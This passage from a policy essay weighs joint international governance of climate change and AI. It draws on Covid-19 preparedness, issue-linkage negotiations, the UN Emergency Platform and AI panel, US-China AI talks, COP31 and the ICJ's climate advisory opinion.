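Covid-19 tested many countries' plans at once, and some of the countries rated best prepared did badly. The 2019 Global Health Security Index rated the United States first in the world for preparedness and Britain second, but both went on to have high death rates.

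A 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries found that preparedness scores did not predict infection rates. People's trust in their government and in one another predicted them better. But in 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues adjusted the death figures for undercounting and population age, and found that countries with higher scores had done better on average, though the United States remained an exception. General preparation therefore probably helped somewhat, though less than its supporters had hoped.

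Britain's national risk register shows how a general register can mislead. In the 2017 edition, the government estimated that a new infectious disease other than influenza might kill up to 100 people. It rated pandemic influenza as a far greater danger and had planned mainly for that. The official Covid-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, relied too heavily on a single scenario, and spread responsibility across too many committees. It recommended creating one independent body to advise on preparing for all civil emergencies.

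That recommendation supports a shared body for assessment and advice, at least within one country. However, the same inquiry found that officials had put off some pandemic work to prepare for leaving the European Union without a trade deal. A general emergency staff is useful because it can move between threats, but whichever threat worries ministers most can take up all of its time. The preparations for leaving the EU did give Britain some useful extra staff training and medical supplies.

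South Korea did well early in the Covid-19 pandemic largely because it had made specific preparations. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, it changed its rules so that companies could get new tests approved quickly in an emergency. Within weeks of its first Covid-19 case, it was testing on a large scale. AI may require specific preparation too. Spare food and generators help in many disasters, but dealing with a faulty AI model may also require people who already know how to shut it down.

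### When a package deal helps

Joint governance could also help by allowing governments to trade concessions on one risk for concessions on the other. Researchers call this issue linkage. Suppose two countries are negotiating over two subjects, and the numbers show how much each country would gain or lose:

| Agreement | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| First subject only | +5 | −2 |
| Second subject only | −1 | +4 |
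| Both together | +4 | +2 |

Each agreement would fail alone because one country would lose from it, but together they leave both countries better off. The package works only because each country gains most on a different subject. If country A's loss on the second subject were 6 instead of 1, it would lose 1 overall and refuse the package.

There is good evidence that linking issues can help negotiators reach agreement. Paul Poast studied negotiations over military alliances in Europe between 1860 and 1945, including those that failed, and found that an offer of trade concessions made agreement substantially more likely. Christina Davis found that linking farm trade to other goods helped open protected farm markets, partly because exporters who stood to gain lobbied against the farmers.

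Linkage has also helped the climate. The Kyoto Protocol could not take effect without Russia once the United States had refused to join. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised to speed up ratification of the protocol. Russia ratified it that November.

The recent treaty on life in the high seas also grew out of a package. In 2011 negotiators agreed to treat several subjects together, including the sharing of benefits from marine genetic resources, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Poorer countries cared a lot about those benefits, while European governments especially wanted protected areas. The package worked, but governments didn't adopt the treaty until 2023, twelve years later.

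### When one dispute blocks the rest

The world trade talks that began in Doha in 2001 followed the rule that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed. They broke down in 2008, largely over how far poorer countries could raise tariffs to protect their farmers from surges of imports. Under the rule, that dispute also held up unrelated agreements. In 2013 governments took out the part on customs procedures, which hardly anyone opposed in principle, and finished it separately.

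The chemicals treaties had a similar failure on a smaller scale. At the 2013 joint meetings, the president of the Stockholm conference offered a "take it or leave it" package of compliance rules for both the Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that many African countries, India, Iran and the European Union objected, and the package failed under both treaties. According to the theory, this was likely because both parts of the package raised the same dispute over who should be able to start a case against a country, so no country could make up for a loss on one treaty with a gain on the other.

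A dispute can also spread between treaties when nobody intends a trade. At the 2025 joint meetings, two countries in the Central and Eastern European group blocked their region's candidates for the committees of all three treaties. Because the meetings were held together, all three treaties lost those members at once. The same dispute might have broken out at separate meetings, so the merger may not have caused it.

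### A climate and AI package between the United States and China

A package deal between the United States and China would work only if each country wanted something from the other that it could not get more easily alone. China could offer faster emissions cuts, but the present American government would give little in return, since it has left the Paris Agreement and promotes fossil fuels. China badly wants advanced American chips, but selling them would strengthen the rival whose AI the United States fears most.

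A different American government might find a better trade. It could let in more Chinese batteries and solar panels in return for China's agreement to outside checks on the most powerful AI systems. The imports would please China and cut American emissions. But American manufacturers would lobby hard against the deal, and China might suspect that the checks were a cover for spying.

The package would also have to do better than two separate negotiations. Suppose an AI agreement has a 50% chance of success alone, a climate agreement has a 20% chance, and the two are equally valuable. Separate talks would then produce 0.7 agreements on average. Tied talks produce either both agreements or neither, so they do better only if the package has more than a 35% chance of success. If tying the talks created no new trades, and success on one issue did not affect the other, the chance of getting both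 would be 10%, so linkage would have to more than triple it.

Some agreements are too important to put at risk by tying them to others. When China suspended climate talks with the United States in 2022 over a visit to Taiwan, the two governments lost several months of diplomacy. If an AI agreement had depended on those talks, they might also have lost their means of warning each other about a dangerous AI system at a time when they especially distrusted each other.

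After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, President Carter used the emergency hotline between Washington and Moscow to protest, then asked the Senate to delay its vote on a nuclear arms treaty. The hotline stayed open. An AI hotline and basic rules for reporting accidents should likewise not depend on what else the two countries negotiate.

### Which kind of joint governance the record supports

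Shared assessment has performed best, partly because it requires so little. Britain and the United States have both covered climate change and AI in one official document at low cost, and Britain's Covid-19 inquiry called for more shared advice. But there is little evidence that governments act differently after reading such reports. An international assessment would be more useful if it were tied to a decision someone already has to make, such as the size of a grain reserve or the safety rules for a power grid.

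The case for coordination is strong only where people do overlapping work. Joint exercises between AI companies and electricity, food and emergency officials would make sense, since they could all face the same blackout. The UN's planned Emergency Platform might provide some of this coordination in a crisis. Merging the climate and AI secretariats would probably achieve, at best, the modest savings of the chemicals merger, while helping delegates less and causing more disruption.

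No past case supports shared authority over two such different risks, partly because nobody has tried it, so the lack of precedent does not show that it would fail. But the World Trade Organization, one of the strongest international bodies, grew powerful by handling trade, a single broad field that its members wanted to open up. Governments have firmly resisted a central authority on the environment, even though they already cooperate in that field. Creating a shared authority for climate change and AI would mean starting with the hardest form of central authority.

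Before a smaller joint office opens, its founders could time how long agencies take to respond to a simulated drought and cyberattack, then repeat the exercise three years later. This would at least give them the baseline that Risby and Amador needed to check the savings but did not have.

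## What governments have agreed to so far

### The UN Emergency Platform

No treaty or UN resolution puts climate change and AI under one authority. Governments have come closest with the Emergency Platform, which Guterres proposed in 2021 and detailed in the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023). He meant it for "complex global shocks", sudden disasters that harm much of the world and spread across sectors. His examples included climate disasters, pandemics and large-scale cyberattacks, so a worldwide drought and an AI-enabled attack on power grids could both have qualified. His reasoning, which Kosolapova of the policy institute IISD summarises, was close to that of polycrisis researchers.

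The platform would have been a set of protocols rather than a standing body. Under Guterres's plan, the General Assembly would authorise the secretary-general in advance to activate them. When a shock struck, the secretary-general would consult the presidents of the General Assembly and the Security Council, then bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and researchers. Participants would commit to specific help and be accountable for delivering it. The platform could not give governments orders. It would close after a limited period unless the secretary-general extended it.

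In March 2022, within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Guterres had already set up a similar crisis group on food, energy and finance without any new authority. The Stimson Center's *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* describes the emergency platform as a way to convene people automatically, which would mainly have saved time.

The platform's automatic activation drew most of the objections. Many governments, particularly in poorer countries, worried about their sovereignty and didn't want a secretary-general to decide alone when an emergency had begun. Others thought the platform would duplicate existing agencies or intrude on the Security Council's work. Some American conservatives called it a UN plan to seize emergency powers, which was wrong because the plan involved no such powers. But whoever declares an emergency does gain influence, so it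 was reasonable to ask who should decide.

The Pact for the Future, which governments adopted in September 2024, kept the idea of a complex global shock but dropped the platform. It defines such shocks by how many countries and sectors they affect, whatever the cause, though an armed conflict alone does not count. It supports the secretary-general's role in convening governments and asks him to consider ways to improve the UN's response "within existing authorities". It says responses should rest on national ownership and consent. Russia still tried at the last minute to add a line against UN interference in domestic affairs, but 143 countries voted not to consider it.

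As of December 2026, governments do not appear to have approved any protocols for an Emergency Platform, and nobody has convened one. They rejected granting authority in advance, which is discouraging for supporters of shared authority. But there is no sign that they objected to one procedure covering both droughts and cyberattacks, and supporters of shared coordination can find that mildly encouraging.

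### The UN's panel and dialogue on AI

In the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact for the Future, governments promised to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. The General Assembly created both in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and assess existing research. Its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it, and its mandate excludes military AI.

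The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, although two of the members are American. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

In its preliminary report in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. They also face what the panel calls an evidence dilemma, because good evidence of a danger may come too late for them to act on it.

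The panel counts more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to company codes, and finds that their effectiveness is rarely measured. It describes the existing summits, standards bodies and networks as "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and suggests a permanent UN forum as one way to keep governments, scientists and AI developers talking. This is evidence that separate institutions don't automatically stay in contact, even when they all deal with AI. The panel wants the forum to complement existing bodies, so it isn't asking for a central authority.

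The resolution that created the panel and the dialogue lists subjects such as safety, human rights and the gap between rich and poor countries. It does not seem to single out climate or energy. But the panel has full discretion over what it includes, and one of the seven domains in its report covers "security, systems and environmental implications", according to the United Nations (2026). The panel can also publish short thematic briefs before its full report in 2027, so it could probably publish one on how AI will affect electricity demand without a new mandate.

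The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 to discuss the panel's findings, not to negotiate a treaty. According to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, participants met in four thematic groups. ITU runs the Dialogue's secretariat with UNESCO, the secretary-general's office and the UN's digital technology office, and the next meeting will be in New York in May 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The secretariat includes no climate or environmental agency, and adding one would be an easy way to create the contact between climate and AI bodies that supporters of separate institutions want.

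### Washington, Beijing and the AI companies

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for advanced AI, announced a bilateral dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans say "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese say "AI". Neither announcement defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one, or mentions climate or energy.

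On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US government restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected.

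Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state outlet Global Times. It is unclear whether the AI exchange due that month took place as a separate session. The discussion of energy was about oil. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump spoke of keeping energy flowing through the Strait of Hormuz.

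The agreement is limited, and either side could abandon it in a dispute over chips or Taiwan. Still, two governments reached it without waiting for nearly two hundred others. That fits the argument that a few countries could do much of the governing of frontier AI, whereas a climate deal needs nearly every country.

On 29 September, Trump also signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. None of those terms concerns energy or emissions, and no other government is a party to the accord.

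### What happened at COP31

The climate summit in Antalya ended on 22 November, two days late, without an overall agreement. The Turkish and Australian organisers had proposed two general decisions, together called the Antalya Pact. The last draft acknowledged that warming would pass 1.5 °C and said that countries should limit how far and for how long. It referred to carbon capture but didn't explicitly mention fossil fuels. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected, and without consensus the pact has no standing, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026).

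Accounts differ on who was to blame for the pact's collapse, and all of them come from people with an interest in the answer. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, accuse the EU of threatening to walk out unless the text repeated an earlier promise to move away from fossil fuels. They write for Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, and say that many of those countries would have accepted the pact despite its weaknesses. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* cites sources in the Turkish presidency, who said Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels and the EU then objected to provisions on trade. The EU said the final text failed to acknowledge the role of fossil fuels and weakened earlier commitments.

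Governments also agreed on many other issues. Hürriyet counts 36 agenda items, while Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* counts 46 decisions, probably because one item can lead to decisions under more than one treaty. Countries moved the Adaptation Fund, which pays for protection against climate damage, from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement, and agreed on rules for two years of work on climate finance. But they couldn't agree on how to track their promise to triple adaptation finance by 2035. A separate fund for loss and damage has received requests for $2.8 billion from 119 countries.

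Governments also failed to settle how the climate convention makes decisions. Chatterjee and Kung report that the item passes automatically to next year's summit under Rule 16 of the convention's draft rules of procedure. The rules are still a draft after three decades because members have never agreed on when they may vote.

### The American withdrawals

On 7 January 2026, Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations and treaties, including the UN climate convention and the IPCC. The order also covered the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries improve their computer security. The US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, which had begun a year earlier, took effect later that month.

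Leaving the climate convention takes a year from the date of formal notice, so the United States was still legally a member when COP31 met. The IPCC isn't a treaty, so the American government can stop taking part and paying immediately. American scientists can still write for the IPCC if another organisation nominates them. But the panel loses the approval of the government with the largest historical emissions, which weakens the main benefit of its slow, line-by-line procedure.

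The United States is leaving the climate convention and voted against appointing the members of the UN's AI panel, but it agreed to talk to China about AI. A global institution covering both climate and AI would have to attract a government that currently prefers to negotiate directly with other countries on AI and to stay out of climate agreements.

### Texts that mention both subjects

At COP28 in 2023, governments welcomed a UN initiative on using AI for climate action in developing countries. The initiative also covers risks such as AI's energy use. AI seems to have played no major part in the negotiations at COP31, and neither Hürriyet nor Daily Sabah lists it among the outcomes.

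Other bodies have linked climate change and AI more directly. In 2021, UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI under which governments and companies should assess AI's carbon footprint and energy consumption. In December 2025, the UN Environment Assembly adopted a resolution on the environmental sustainability of AI systems. None of these texts is binding, and all concern AI as a user of energy or as a tool. They don't address whether a hotter world would make dangerous AI harder to manage, which is the link the case for joint governance depends on most.

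### A smaller UN without a new leader

In March 2025, Guterres launched UN80, a programme of cuts and mergers timed for the organisation's eightieth anniversary. The General Assembly approved a regular budget of about $3.45 billion for 2026, roughly 7% less than the year before, eliminating around 2,900 posts. A month after the budget's approval, Guterres warned governments that the UN faced "imminent financial collapse" because many of them were not paying their dues in full or on time.

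The proposed mergers would combine bodies that do similar work. For example, officials have studied merging the agencies for women and for population, and an internal memo from 2025 reportedly suggested folding the climate convention's secretariat into the UN Environment Programme. None of the main proposals would combine climate and AI work. Supporters of a shared office could argue that it would save money, but sharing one saved the chemicals treaties little, even though their work overlapped far more than climate and AI work does.

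The next secretary-general's priorities are still unknown. Guterres leaves on 31 December, and by early that month the Security Council had held ten straw polls without choosing a successor, according to Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*. Rebeca Grynspan, the UN's trade chief, led the latest poll with 11 votes in favour and 4 against, but two of the votes against came from permanent members, either of which could veto her. She coordinated the working team of the 2022 crisis group, so she has experience of handling linked shocks. Each candidate has to publish a vision statement, but these are campaign documents, and the winner will be limited to what governments are willing to fund.

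### The duty to cooperate

Some lawyers think governments already owe one another more cooperation than they have agreed to in these negotiations. On 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice found in a unanimous advisory opinion that states have duties under customary law to prevent significant harm to the climate and to cooperate in good faith to do so. Customary law comes from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it, and it generally binds countries whether or not they have signed a treaty.

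In its advisory opinion, which isn't binding, the court said that a country that is outside the climate treaties and doesn't cooperate with their members has to show that its own policies meet its duties under customary law. So the United States doesn't end those duties by leaving the convention, although no court can easily enforce them.

José Jaime Villalobos, Matthijs Maas and Christoph Winter argue in *States Must Mitigate Existential Risk under International Law* that existing rules already oblige governments to reduce existential risks, including those from AI. Applied to AI, their argument would roughly be that a state must take reasonable care that activities on its territory, such as a company training a dangerous AI system, do not seriously harm other states. The greater the possible harm, the more care it must take. If no state can prevent the harm alone, good faith would require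 each state to work with others, for example by warning them about accidents.

This is plausible, but the law is much less settled for AI than for climate change. The rule against harming neighbours grew out of cases about harms such as factory smoke and sea mines. Governments still disagree about whether it binds them in cyberspace, and they have said very little about what it requires for AI. The court was also able to rely on IPCC reports, whose summaries governments had approved, to establish what causes climate change and how dangerous it is. AI has nothing comparable yet. Reports from the UN's AI panel might eventually fill that gap, because a government would find it harder to claim that it didn't know of a danger the panel had described.

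Even if both duties exist, they don't require a joint institution. The court left states a lot of freedom over how they cooperate, so they could meet one duty through climate bodies and the other through AI bodies. However, the opinion may already cover the main physical link between climate change and AI. Under it, a state can break its obligations by failing to regulate emissions from private companies. A government that lets developers build gas plants for data centres without any limits could therefore face a climate claim, even if no new AI law is passed.

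### Two readings of the deadlock

The events of 2026 can look like proof that joint institutions are unrealistic. If governments can't agree on a sentence about fossil fuels after thirty years of negotiations, they seem unlikely to agree on fossil fuels and AI together. COP31 also supports this view because its general pact, which tried to cover everything, failed, while dozens of narrower decisions passed the same week. If those decisions had depended on the pact, they would have failed too.

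Supporters of joint governance can reply that the separate institutions are also failing. The climate convention is losing its second-largest emitter, and its members still can't agree on how to vote. The AI dialogue has no power over companies, and the US-China agreement doesn't define what counts as an incident. It would be unfair to reject joint bodies as politically difficult while excusing the same difficulty in separate ones.

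Both readings are partly right, but the second gives little support to a merger. Whether joining institutions would help depends on why the existing ones fail. A joint body could fix failures caused by two offices not talking to each other or by nobody being responsible for a link, but most of the failures of 2026 had other causes. Governments in Antalya understood one another but disagreed about oil, gas and money. The United States left the climate convention because its president opposes climate policy, and it would presumably leave a joint body for the same reason.

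Some failures happened in the gaps between institutions. No climate agency helps run the AI dialogue, and the few texts that connect AI with energy come from bodies that cannot enforce them. These gaps are small, and governments could close most of them without a new treaty. The Emergency Platform is harder, because only a body that covers many subjects could do its job, and governments rejected even a temporary one. They might accept a platform that the General Assembly, rather than the secretary-general, decides when to activate. It would respond more slowly and be of little use against a cyberattack that is over in minutes, but governments would have time to vote during a drought.
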